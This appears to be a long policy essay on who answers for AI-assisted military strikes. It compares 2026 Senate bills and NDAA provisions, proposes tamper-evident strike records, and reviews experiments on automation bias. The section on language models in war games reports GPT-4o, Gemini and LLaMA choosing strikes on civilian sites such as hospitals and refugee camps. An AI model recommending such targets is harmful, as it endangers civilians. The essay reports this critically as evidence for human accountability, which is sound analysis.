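The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted on 24 February 2020, apply to decision-support systems. One principle requires AI to be "traceable", which means that relevant personnel must understand the technology well enough for their work and that the department must use "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Another principle makes personnel responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.

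Traceability in this sense mainly concerns how a system was built and how it works. Engineers could fully document a model's training data and design without recording what it recommended on a particular night. The Pentagon adopted the principle four years before the 2024 strikes in Iraq, but the military could not establish whether it had used AI in the one that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

### Two revisions by the executive branch

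Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the military had revised its joint targeting doctrine in April, so the 2018 edition is no longer current. Staffs train on doctrine and organise their work around it, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff can change it without asking Congress. If only doctrine required an approver's name, the requirement could disappear in the next edition.

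In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. A day earlier, the House Armed Services Committee had taken up a defence bill that also demanded an update. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive, so the 2023 edition is the best available guide to the rule. A directive is easier to change than a law, and supporters of the Senate bills wanted requirements that a later defence secretary could not withdraw.

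### Schiff's bill: a designated commander

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Four of its clauses matter most here:

- The defence secretary must ensure that a "designated commander" is identified as accountable "for each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed.
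- This commander must "exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".
- The system must keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, including the designated commander's identity, in enough detail for a review after the attack.
- Within 90 days of the law's enactment, the secretary must issue rules that give operations with these systems the same chain of command as operations without them.

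Of the three, only the bill connects a person to the record of what the software did. It also makes the commander accountable regardless of AI's contribution, which rules out the excuse that the machine chose the target.

The difficulty is the definition of a designated commander, which is "the highest ranking commissioned officer within the chain of command" who has operational or administrative authority over the weapon system. The president and the defence secretary are civilians, so the designated commander for a strike in Iran would probably be the four-star head of Central Command. It would not usually be the target engagement authority, the officer who approved the strike. The word "administrative" also complicates the definition, because a ship's crew may answer to one headquarters for operations and to another for training and equipment.

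Schiff may have wanted to stop the Pentagon from blaming a junior officer for decisions that superiors had shaped. That aim is reasonable, and the order that Israel's military leadership issued on 7 October 2023 shows why it matters. But a record that always names the top commander is little help in finding out who decided, since anyone can already look up who commands US forces in the Middle East.

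The rule also might not cover Maven. Its list of functions, which includes recommending "courses of action", describes Maven quite well, but those functions must again belong to a weapon system, and Pentagon lawyers could argue that Maven is not one. If they are right, the rule would not cover the strikes that most need it.

Some of the bill's less prominent clauses are better. Covered systems would have to give operators timely information about the quality and sufficiency of the underlying data, which the staff who approved the school at Minab as a target needed. The bill also allows, but does not require, tests of whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and reject a recommendation.

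### Gillibrand's bill: an accountable person for each application

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. The bill would require the Pentagon to designate several uses of AI as "high-consequence", among them support for lethal targeting decisions, "including intelligence fusion or target recommendation". Maven does both, so the bill would clearly cover it without anyone having to decide whether it is a weapon.

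An official no lower than an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve such an application in writing before the military deployed it. The department would first have to test it, document its known limitations and failure modes, and set up logs good enough to support an investigation.

Each approved application would then need "a clearly identified accountable human decision-maker or accountable chain of decision-makers". These people must have suitable training, the practical ability to pause or override the system, and a procedure for passing doubtful outputs to someone else for review. They must also have access to the information needed to understand significant outputs, as far as technically feasible.

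This rule assigns accountability for each application, whereas Schiff's bill assigns it for each engagement. Identifying the people in charge of a targeting platform helps when investigating whether the military should have deployed it or whether somebody ignored a known defect, but it helps much less in establishing who approved a particular building as a target. Allowing a department to name a chain of posts weakens the rule further, because the department can comply by listing eight posts without saying which one should answer for an error.

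Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to notify the congressional armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence application, and to identify the accountable decision-makers and operators in the notice. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could follow within 48 hours of deployment. The notice would cover the software's deployment rather than individual strikes, so Congress would not learn from it who was responsible for a strike that went wrong.

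### Kelly's bill: records without a name

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June. It would apply to any autonomous weapon or "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates, which is broad enough to cover Maven and a program that counts the people in a building.

Kelly defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander or operator's ability to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. Designers would have to provide for this ability, but despite the title, no clause requires the military to designate the person who has it.

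The record-keeping clause is close to Schiff's. It covers "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a later review. The main difference is that it omits the commander's identity. Like the bill's other design requirements, it also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". A log of operator actions would probably include the account of the analyst who accepted a recommendation. If the general approved the strike by telephone, or on a form in another system, the log might contain nothing about the general.

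Kelly's bill is strongest on learning from mistakes. It would create a central repository for incidents, modelled on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use. Units would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. Near misses are valuable evidence because they are more common than disasters and people are more willing to discuss them. Operators could raise concerns about a system without fear of reprisal. The bill would also establish a civilian harm office under the defence secretary, after most of the existing programme had been dismantled.

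### One strike under the three bills

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical strike. Central Command is bombing an enemy's missile force, and its targeting platform recommends striking a warehouse. A separate program estimates that two people are in the flats next door, and a trained estimator accepts the figure. A brigadier general with target engagement authority receives a list of 60 targets, each with its estimate, and approves the whole list. The flats hold 20 people, and the strike kills most of them.

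| Question | Schiff | Gillibrand | Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who would be named? | Probably the four-star head of Central Command | The person or chain responsible for the application | Nobody, although logs may identify operators |
| Could one name cover thousands of strikes? | Yes, as a "class of engagements" | Yes, for as long as the application is in use | No name is required |
| Could that person never have seen the estimate? | Yes, on a loose reading | Yes | The question does not arise |
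| Must a named person approve the estimate? | No | No | No |

None of the bills guarantees that the brigadier general who made the decision would be named. The record required by Schiff's bill might include the general's approval among the "operator actions", and the chain in Gillibrand's bill might include the general's post. Both depend on how the Pentagon applied the law.

The phrase "class of engagements" in Schiff's bill would let one commander's name cover a whole campaign. The bill contains 13 definitions, including a narrow one for "specific target group" that excludes whole types of target, but it does not define "class of engagements". All attacks on missile sites in Iran could be one class. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a Pentagon official stated in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed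 to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. A single commander reviewing all of those targets without sleeping would have had less than three minutes for each.

Schiff's bill requires "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", which is more plausibly read in light of the design clause, under which the commander exercises judgement partly by limiting the system's targets, area and period of operation. A commander who set those limits on Monday could then claim to have controlled a strike on Thursday without looking at its estimate. A stricter reading would require the commander to judge each strike personally and so exclude one who had not seen the estimate, but a four-star officer could not comply at that pace. Gillibrand's bill requires only that the accountable people have access to the basis for an output, although people often do not read the material available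 to them.

None of the bills requires the collateral damage estimate itself to carry a person's name. This is the most serious omission for cases such as Hawija and the Malaka house in Gaza, where the approver relied on a figure that was far too low. Schiff's bill may not cover the program that counted two people in the flats, because the program recommended neither a target nor a course of action. Gillibrand's would clearly cover it as AI used in support of lethal targeting. If the Pentagon treated the program as a separate application, someone would at least be accountable for putting it into use.

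The bills would work better together. Gillibrand's bill covers targeting software most clearly, Schiff's ties a commander to the record, and Kelly's would collect information on near misses. Two changes to Schiff's wording would let the record identify the right person. The designated commander should be the officer who approved the strike, and "class of engagements" should not apply when the estimate forecasts civilian casualties. These changes would still miss strikes where the estimate wrongly forecasts no civilian casualties, so the record should also name the person who accepted the estimate.

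### What went into the defence bill

All three bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and none has become law on its own. Their best chance of passing was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The committee approved its version of the 2027 act in a closed session on 10 June by 18 votes to 9.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the defense bill took most of its language on autonomy from another bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee emphasised human responsibility but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill kept Kelly's central phrase as well. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as a way to keep humans in authority over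 lethal force.

Three sections of the House and Senate versions bear on who answers for a strike.

| Section | What it requires | How close it comes to a name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate 1647 | Weapons and targeting AI that allow "ultimate human responsibility", with two risk tiers, testing and an incident repository | A commander or operator must be able to supervise and intervene |
| Senate 1653 | Regulations that keep the use of force under a clear, accountable human chain of command | A chain |
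| House 1524 | An update of Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that supports decisions on force, including rules on human responsibility and traceability | Left to the Pentagon |

Section 1653 comes closest to Schiff's idea, but as Just Security describes it, it requires an accountable chain, not a designated commander for each engagement. Its effect would depend heavily on the regulations, because the defence secretary could satisfy it by restating that commanders are responsible for what their commands do. That is already the rule, as General McKenzie acknowledged after the Kabul strike.

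Unlike Kelly's bill, Section 1647 would usefully require the Pentagon to sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgement they need to limit risks to its own personnel and to civilians. The Pentagon would also have to train operators to question and override the software's output.

The House version is less prescriptive but more precise about software. Section 1524 (section 1513 in an earlier House Armed Services Committee print) would close the gap in the directive by updating it to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. The update must address auditability and accountability, but the Pentagon would write the rules and could decide that a log of user accounts was enough.

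### The negotiated bill of 8 December

The bill moved slowly through Congress, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House first voted down the terms for debating it, then passed it on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility attached. In the Senate, a motion to limit debate on taking up the committee's bill failed on 14 July, with 46 votes against and 50 of the 60 it needed in favour. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's version.

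Negotiators from the two chambers normally merge such texts into a compromise. The result appears to be the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed on the afternoon of 8 December and named after the chairman of the House committee. It is a new bill with nine divisions, some of them on matters outside defence, such as forests and water projects. The printed version had no bill number, and the bill still needed to pass both chambers and be signed by the president.

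Its first two titles deal with buying and developing equipment. They include autonomy requirements for unmanned vessels and a pilot programme on data security for AI, but no section heading there concerns responsibility for a strike. Whether sections 1647, 1653 and 1524 survive depends on later titles, and the earlier versions do not reliably show what those will contain, since negotiators often drop or soften provisions that only one chamber wanted. Even if all three sections survived intact, the law would not clearly require the name of the officer who approved each strike, only a human chain of command and better records of what the software did.

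### Speed, flexibility and the cost of a name

Supporters of the Senate provisions argue partly that they serve the country's own interests. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) quotes the view that Congress was responding to "public and allied concern" that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed. Allies who share intelligence or bases have reason to care, as the Netherlands learned after Hawija. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to use the defence bill to ensure the Pentagon meets its legal obligations as it develops AI systems.

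Clark gave a more practical reason. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check each other's work without being told to. Software can consider the same factors, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision. If software replaces much of the staff's work, the approving officer becomes one of the few people left who might notice a mistake, so it matters more that this officer knows the decision is theirs.

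The main objections concern speed and flexibility. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight". But he worried that controls could make the military miss opportunities, and that lawmakers would be slow to loosen them as the software improved. This is a fair concern about a statute such as Schiff's bill, which ties the Pentagon to its AI principles as they stood on 1 January 2025. That prevents a later secretary from weakening them but also makes it harder to benefit from improvements.

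The objection that a rule would slow down strikes is weaker against recording a name than against requiring a review. Every planned strike already has an approving officer, and a system that can propose a thousand targets in a day can store who accepted each one. Having that officer examine the evidence takes longer. Schiff's bill is open to this objection because it requires the designated commander to conduct an independent review before an attack on a target that nobody had previously authorised. If only a four-star officer can be the designated commander, a mobile missile launcher could be gone before the review took place. If the officer with target engagement authority qualifies, the rule adds little to what commanders already have to do.

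Critics who want stronger rules worry that the bills require too little. Just Security points out that the Senate bills do not say how much time or information a person needs for human control to be a real safeguard, and do not address the pace of operations. Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, an average of 425 a day. A law could require a named commander for every one of those targets without ensuring that any commander had considered the civilians nearby.

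Congress could avoid much of this conflict by putting the duty to keep records in a statute and leaving the review requirements to a Pentagon directive. Recording who approved a strike and who accepted its collateral-damage estimate is simple, inexpensive and unlikely to go out of date as a requirement. How long a review must take, and for which targets, depends on the weapon and the quality of the software, so the Pentagon could revise those requirements as long as it had to publish the changes.

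### What states have agreed internationally

States have endorsed a human chain of command several times in non-binding documents. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one principle, states must ensure accountability, including by operating such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

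The United States used almost the same phrase in its 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration is broader than the 2019 principles because it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It also repeats the Pentagon's idea that defence personnel should be able to audit a system's data and design.

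Agreeing to have a chain of command commits a state to little, since every regular army already has one, and the chain at Hawija was complete. None of these documents requires a state to record who in the chain approved a strike, or to tell anyone outside it.

Even this limited agreement has become harder to maintain. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. The United States and China did not endorse them.

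A group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under the 1980s convention, is holding the talks most likely to lead to binding rules. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a text. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority for the group to complete its work with a view to negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even if the conference decided to negotiate a treaty, drafting and ratification would take years, and no treaty now in force requires a state to identify the officer who approved a strike. The group's subject is also narrower than the problem before Congress, because it deals with weapons that select and engage targets themselves. A new treaty might therefore not apply to a strike that software recommended and a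 commander approved.

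## What a record of the decision must contain, and whether human review works

A strike record has to let someone who was not there reconstruct what the approver saw and could have asked for. If a law required only that each record name the commander, investigators would still have to find out what the commander knew.

A good record can also show how much reviewing the approver did, but it cannot guarantee that the review was useful. Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes have had mixed results.

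### What an investigator has to reconstruct

Investigators need the approver's name and the order that gave that officer the power to approve strikes, including the limits on that power. They also need the collateral damage estimate as it stood at sign-off and any earlier versions, which at Hawija would have shown how the estimate fell to zero.

If software contributed to the decision, the record must include the software's exact version and a copy of what it displayed. Even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same request, so running it again may not reproduce what the approver saw.

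A record can easily mislead readers about the age of the data. A database entry can have one date for when someone observed the site and another for when someone last confirmed the entry. At Minab, where officials reportedly kept revalidating the old entry, only the observation date would have shown an approver that the data was old.

The record should include warnings and objections along with the replies to them, because the commander may have had a good answer. The system can automatically log when the approver opened the file and approved the strike. The approver has to supply the reason, which should explain why the expected harm was acceptable for this particular target.

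In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, describes software that filters out alternative targets and displays a single "best" one. He distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. A commander with automation bias gives too little weight to other options on the screen, while the commander Talbert describes sees no other options. To show this problem, a record of the decision would have to include the targets that the software ranked lower or left out.

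A writer in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, proposed in 2026 that operators and commanders say some of this information aloud. In the writer's example, a commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's model has recommended. The operator would read out the recommendation, the model's identifier, its confidence and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. If the data were suspect or the model had recently changed, a flag would trigger extra documentation and a later review but would not stop the strike.

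In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan wants documentation to cover a system's whole life, including decisions that operators, commanders and legal advisers made long before the strike. She also wants the records kept in a form that supports independent review.

### Tying an entry to a person

A personal login shows whose account approved a strike, and a role such as "night duty director" shows what authority the account had. Investigators need both, because they would have to find an old duty roster to identify the officer from the role alone, and a name alone doesn't show whether the officer was on duty.

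A digital signature is stronger evidence than a login. The officer holds a secret key, usually on a smart card that requires a PIN, and the card uses the key to compute a code from the exact contents of the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the officer's key produced the code and that the contents have not changed. If someone changes the estimate from two to twelve after sign-off, the check fails. But the signature identifies a card, so it proves little if the officer left the card in a terminal that others were using.

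When staff share an account, the record doesn't show which person made each entry. Staff in a busy operations room may keep one account open for a whole shift to save time, so every approval appears under the same name. Automated programs cause a similar problem. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that in civilian companies the accounts and credentials used by programs outnumber human identities by more than 80 to 1. They warn that when one AI agent delegates work to another, organisations rarely specify who is accountable. On a targeting platform, the entry "estimate updated by service account 7" could be accurate but useless to an investigator unless the system also recorded who had started the process.

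If a general approves a strike by telephone and a captain types in the approval, the login identifies only the captain. A recording of the call is the best evidence of the general's decision, as the radio recordings from Kunduz were for Georg Klein's. Without a recording, the captain should read the decision back to the general and enter it as a report of what the general said. The general can sign later, as long as the record gives both the time of the call and the actual time of the signature.

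### Detecting later changes

Engineers can build a log that reveals later edits. For each entry, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It includes this hash in the next entry, so every entry depends on all the earlier ones. To hide a change to an estimate, someone would have to recompute the hash of that entry and every later one.

An administrator who controlled the whole log could do that. The system should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an organisation outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general's office. The office would not need to see the secret contents. If the log later produced a different hash, the inspector would know somebody had changed it. Staff could still correct mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

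This method protects false entries as well as true ones. It would not reveal that somebody had invented a gunman before saving the entry, which is roughly what some sources alleged about the logs at Baghuz. Comparing the entry with the video might reveal this, so the system should protect the video in the same way. A hash cannot restore a deleted file, but it can prove that the file once existed.

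### The same strike in two records

In this invented example, a militia assembles attack drones in a workshop beside a bakery with a flat above it. The local commander may approve strikes with up to three expected casualties. The estimate is two, the commander approves, and the strike kills eleven people in the flat. A bare record might look like this:

> Approved: Brigadier General R. Hale, 9 May, 02:14.

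A full record would contain much more.

| Question | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Who approved it, and under what authority? | Brigadier General R. Hale, target engagement authority, personal signature at 02:14:05. Order 14 of 2 May allows up to three expected casualties |
| Which estimate did Hale see? | Two casualties. Major T. Osei accepted this figure at 01:40 |
| What did software contribute? | Targeting platform, version 6.3, recommended the workshop. Occupancy program, version 2.8, put two people in the flat |
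| How old were the data? | Phone data from 30 April, satellite image from 29 March |
| What did the platform leave out? | Two other workshops, which it ranked lower |
| Were there warnings? | "Phone network down since 3 May. Count may be low." Displayed to Osei and Hale |
| Did anyone object? | Captain L. Ferrer, 01:52: displaced families arrived on 7 May, request drone surveillance. Operations officer, 01:58: no drone until 06:00 |
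| How long did the review take? | Hale opened the file at 02:11:20 and Ferrer's note at 02:12:10 |
| Why did Hale approve it? | "Drones from this site hit our base twice this week. Next launch expected at dawn. Two casualties acceptable." |

An investigator can learn from the bare record whom to interview. The record doesn't establish that Hale had the authority to approve the strike, and Hale could truthfully reply that the estimate was only two.

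The full record would make the interview much harder for Hale, who had opened a note about new residents and still wrote that two casualties were acceptable. The expected launch at dawn might justify striking before a drone was available, but it doesn't explain why nobody raised the estimate. Osei would also have to explain why he accepted a nine-day-old phone count despite a warning that the network was down.

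The log shows that Hale opened Ferrer's note, but not that Hale read it properly. A review of less than three minutes could be careless, but Hale might have already heard a full briefing. It would still take a legal judgement to decide whether the harm Hale should have expected was excessive.

Some proposed systems would produce a record that falls between these two. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a formal model for attacks on an enemy's AI systems. A link called "isAssessedBy" ties each assessment to a human decision-maker, and reviewers can also trace which likelihood and severity values triggered a requirement to reduce the harm. This record is better than a bare name, but the link alone would not show whether the decision-maker had looked at those values.

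### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Accounts of 20-second checks in Gaza suggest that officers under pressure may approve whatever software proposes. Recent experiments with military participants have mostly found less deference, though in easier conditions.

In the largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes, reports strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

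*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

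The study is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust software more than people. It is weaker evidence that they would catch an error, because an officer can trust an analyst more than a program and still check neither well. The result on detailed information is also not entirely reassuring, because if explanations make officers more willing to accept a recommendation, they help when it is right but may do harm when it is wrong.

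In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested the effect of wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries, who took the same test in 2022.

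In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These rates understate how often people switched when the AI was wrong, because the totals include trials in which it was right. For trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

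Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than deference. This figure is probably too high. The study counted advice as followed only if the participant switched, and its totals suggest that it included people who had been right from the start and sensibly kept their answer. (AI advice in 44 percent of five easier rounds for 236 cadets comes to about 519 trials, and the study counts 516.)

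Distrust can still be deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the same paper, the crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible if the description of its testing is accurate, which is a reason to show approvers the version and test status of their software.

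Horowitz and Kahn published the original experiment, with 9,000 adults, in 2024. They found that over-reliance began among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew more. The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, which fits this pattern, but they also took the test three years later, when AI tools were much more common.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in Australia in which 81 officer cadets played a gunner operating a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect. The labels made no detectable difference, even when they were correct, apparently because the cadets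 trusted their own eyes. However, a sample of 81 could miss a small effect.

Other experiments found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified people in a simulation as enemies or civilian allies and then received a random opinion from a robot. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent in both experiments. They were less willing to reverse a civilian identification than an enemy one, so bad advice was less likely to persuade them to attack.

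The most worrying numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

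The task probably explains the difference between the cadets and the radiologists better than military training does. The West Point cadets received advice that was wrong about half the time, and in the easier rounds they could check it against a visual guide. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row and faced a harder judgement. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found more automation bias when a system had been consistently accurate.

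A commander who reads that two people live in a flat is in a position more like the radiologists', because the software may have been right for weeks and the commander cannot see into the flat. None of these experiments measured whether officers notice when a casualty estimate is too low, as it was at Hawija and at the Malaka house in Gaza. The West Point study also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no alert. Some Central Command staff may have made such an error before the Minab strike.

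### Which targets language models choose

The reviewer's importance depends partly on what the software proposes. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises. In each, a single model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on military sites, dual-use sites such as railway stations, and civilian sites such as refugee camps.

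Gemini chose at least one civilian target in 16.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA in 66.7 percent. These percentages can make such choices seem more frequent than they were. Each simulation contains up to 252 choices, and LLaMA, the worst of the three, averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 1.4 percent of that maximum. Even a low rate is a serious failing, because the civilian options included hospitals and refugee camps.

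To compare the models' tolerance for civilian harm, Drinkall gave each type of dual-use or civilian target a fixed casualty value based on three past attacks, for example 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models moved towards deadlier types of target as the crisis continued. The values do not reflect who would have been at a particular site.

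The set-up may have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes. There were no human players for comparison, and nobody had adapted the models for military use. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The differences between models matter more for record-keeping than the rates do. Given the same scenarios, LLaMA chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini, so an investigator who knew only that "AI" had contributed to a strike would still need to know which model was used.

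### Proposals for better review

Talbert proposes three safeguards. The first is to show analysts the software's recommendation but hide its confidence score until they have recorded their own judgement. Otherwise, analysts who see a score such as 94 percent can make up their minds before looking at the evidence.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested a stricter version of this idea with lay participants in Spain, including 150 in its first experiment. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty either before or after seeing an AI's wrong assessment, and they were less accurate when they saw the assessment first. This supports hiding the recommendation as well as the score when there is time.

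The procedure in The Cove seems to conflict with Talbert's, because the operator reads out the AI's confidence score before the commander approves. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, would also give people the AI's confidence and reasoning during a proportionality assessment. They tested the idea only in a simulation with assumed values for trust and workload. The proposals are compatible if the analyst judges first and the commander hears the score later. The record should then include the analyst's first and final judgements. After a few months, the records would show how often analysts changed their minds after seeing the score, and whether they were right to.

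Talbert would also require the approver to explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and would pause the authorisation if the approver could not. The sentence has to be specific enough for investigators to check, like Hale's claim about two attacks in a week. "Valid target, within limits" would fit almost any strike. Hale's last phrase, "two casualties acceptable", would have been better with a reply to Ferrer's note.

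His third safeguard is that the person who finds a target should not be the one who approves it. He acknowledges that US forces mostly work this way already. Separation does little if the approver has no independent information, as at Hawija. Under The Cove's rule, a second authority must approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected harm. This rule has the same weakness as the casualty threshold, because an estimate that is too low would not trigger it. Old data or an unanswered objection would be a better trigger, and either would have required a second approval for Hale's strike.

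Two ideas that are easier to implement seem clearly worth adopting. Talbert points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default, so designers should make both equally easy. The Cove suggests that the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful based on evidence the unit holds independently of the AI. This question probably matters most, because people in the experiments seemed to catch errors mainly when they had something to check the software against.

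Better review of each target would not limit the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky warns that because software finds lawful targets so much faster than analysts do, lawful attacks could cause far more destruction even if reviewers made no mistakes. He and Yuval Shany suggest presuming that a software-assisted strike is illegal if it exceeds a fixed level of civilian harm, or permitting such strikes only against high-value targets. Unlike the American casualty threshold, this presumption would count against the legality of the strike itself. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define and that a strict limit could encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

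### Delay, secrecy and paperwork

Software can automatically log versions, data ages and opening times, so most of a full record takes none of the approver's time. A written reason might take 20 seconds. For the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran, that comes to about five and a half hours, divided among several approvers. A five-minute review of each target would take 83 hours. That would be a serious burden on the day, but staff can review planned targets in advance. Talbert accepts that his safeguards also require manpower and that some are impractical in missile defence, where seconds matter. For an urgent strike in self-defence, staff could keep the voice recording and write the rest of the record afterwards, noting when they wrote it.

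Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of a record secret, such as protecting intelligence sources and named officers or concealing weaknesses in software. These reasons justify restricting who reads the record, but not leaving it incomplete. A public version could identify the approver by post and by a number that an inspector general can match to a name. But an inspector who answers to the same department may never publish anything, so someone outside it, such as a judge or a congressional committee with security clearance, should be able to see the full version.

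Defensive paperwork is harder to prevent. Officers who expect a prosecutor to read their reasons may copy phrases a lawyer has approved. Analysts may attach a warning to every target to avoid blame, making it easy to miss the one that matters. Auditors can look for identical reasons across many strikes, and commanders can require each objection to include a fact and a requested action, as Ferrer's did. Protection from reprisals, as in Senator Kelly's bill, would help analysts who are afraid to speak but would not reduce excessive warnings.

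Approval by habit is the hardest problem because it is partly rational. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. A high approval rate doesn't prove that review has failed, since staff may have removed the bad targets before the officer saw them.

Armed forces could measure the problem by planting wrong targets in exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports similarly test their security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. The planted errors should include misidentified objects, old data and estimates that are too low. If the exercises also varied the time available for each target, they would give the Pentagon and Congress evidence for setting a minimum review time, which the Senate bills do not specify.

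## Who can fairly be held responsible when a model supplied the estimate

An officer can review a strike carefully, leave a full record of the decision and still kill far more civilians than expected. Suppose the target is an enemy army radio station in a residential street, and a model estimates that the strike will kill two civilians. The officer with target engagement authority has used the model for months, knows of no fault in it and sees no warning. The station is important enough to justify two civilian deaths but not thirty. The officer approves the strike, which kills thirty civilians.

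Investigators could easily find this officer's name. They might not find anybody who deserves blame, and some philosophers call that a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

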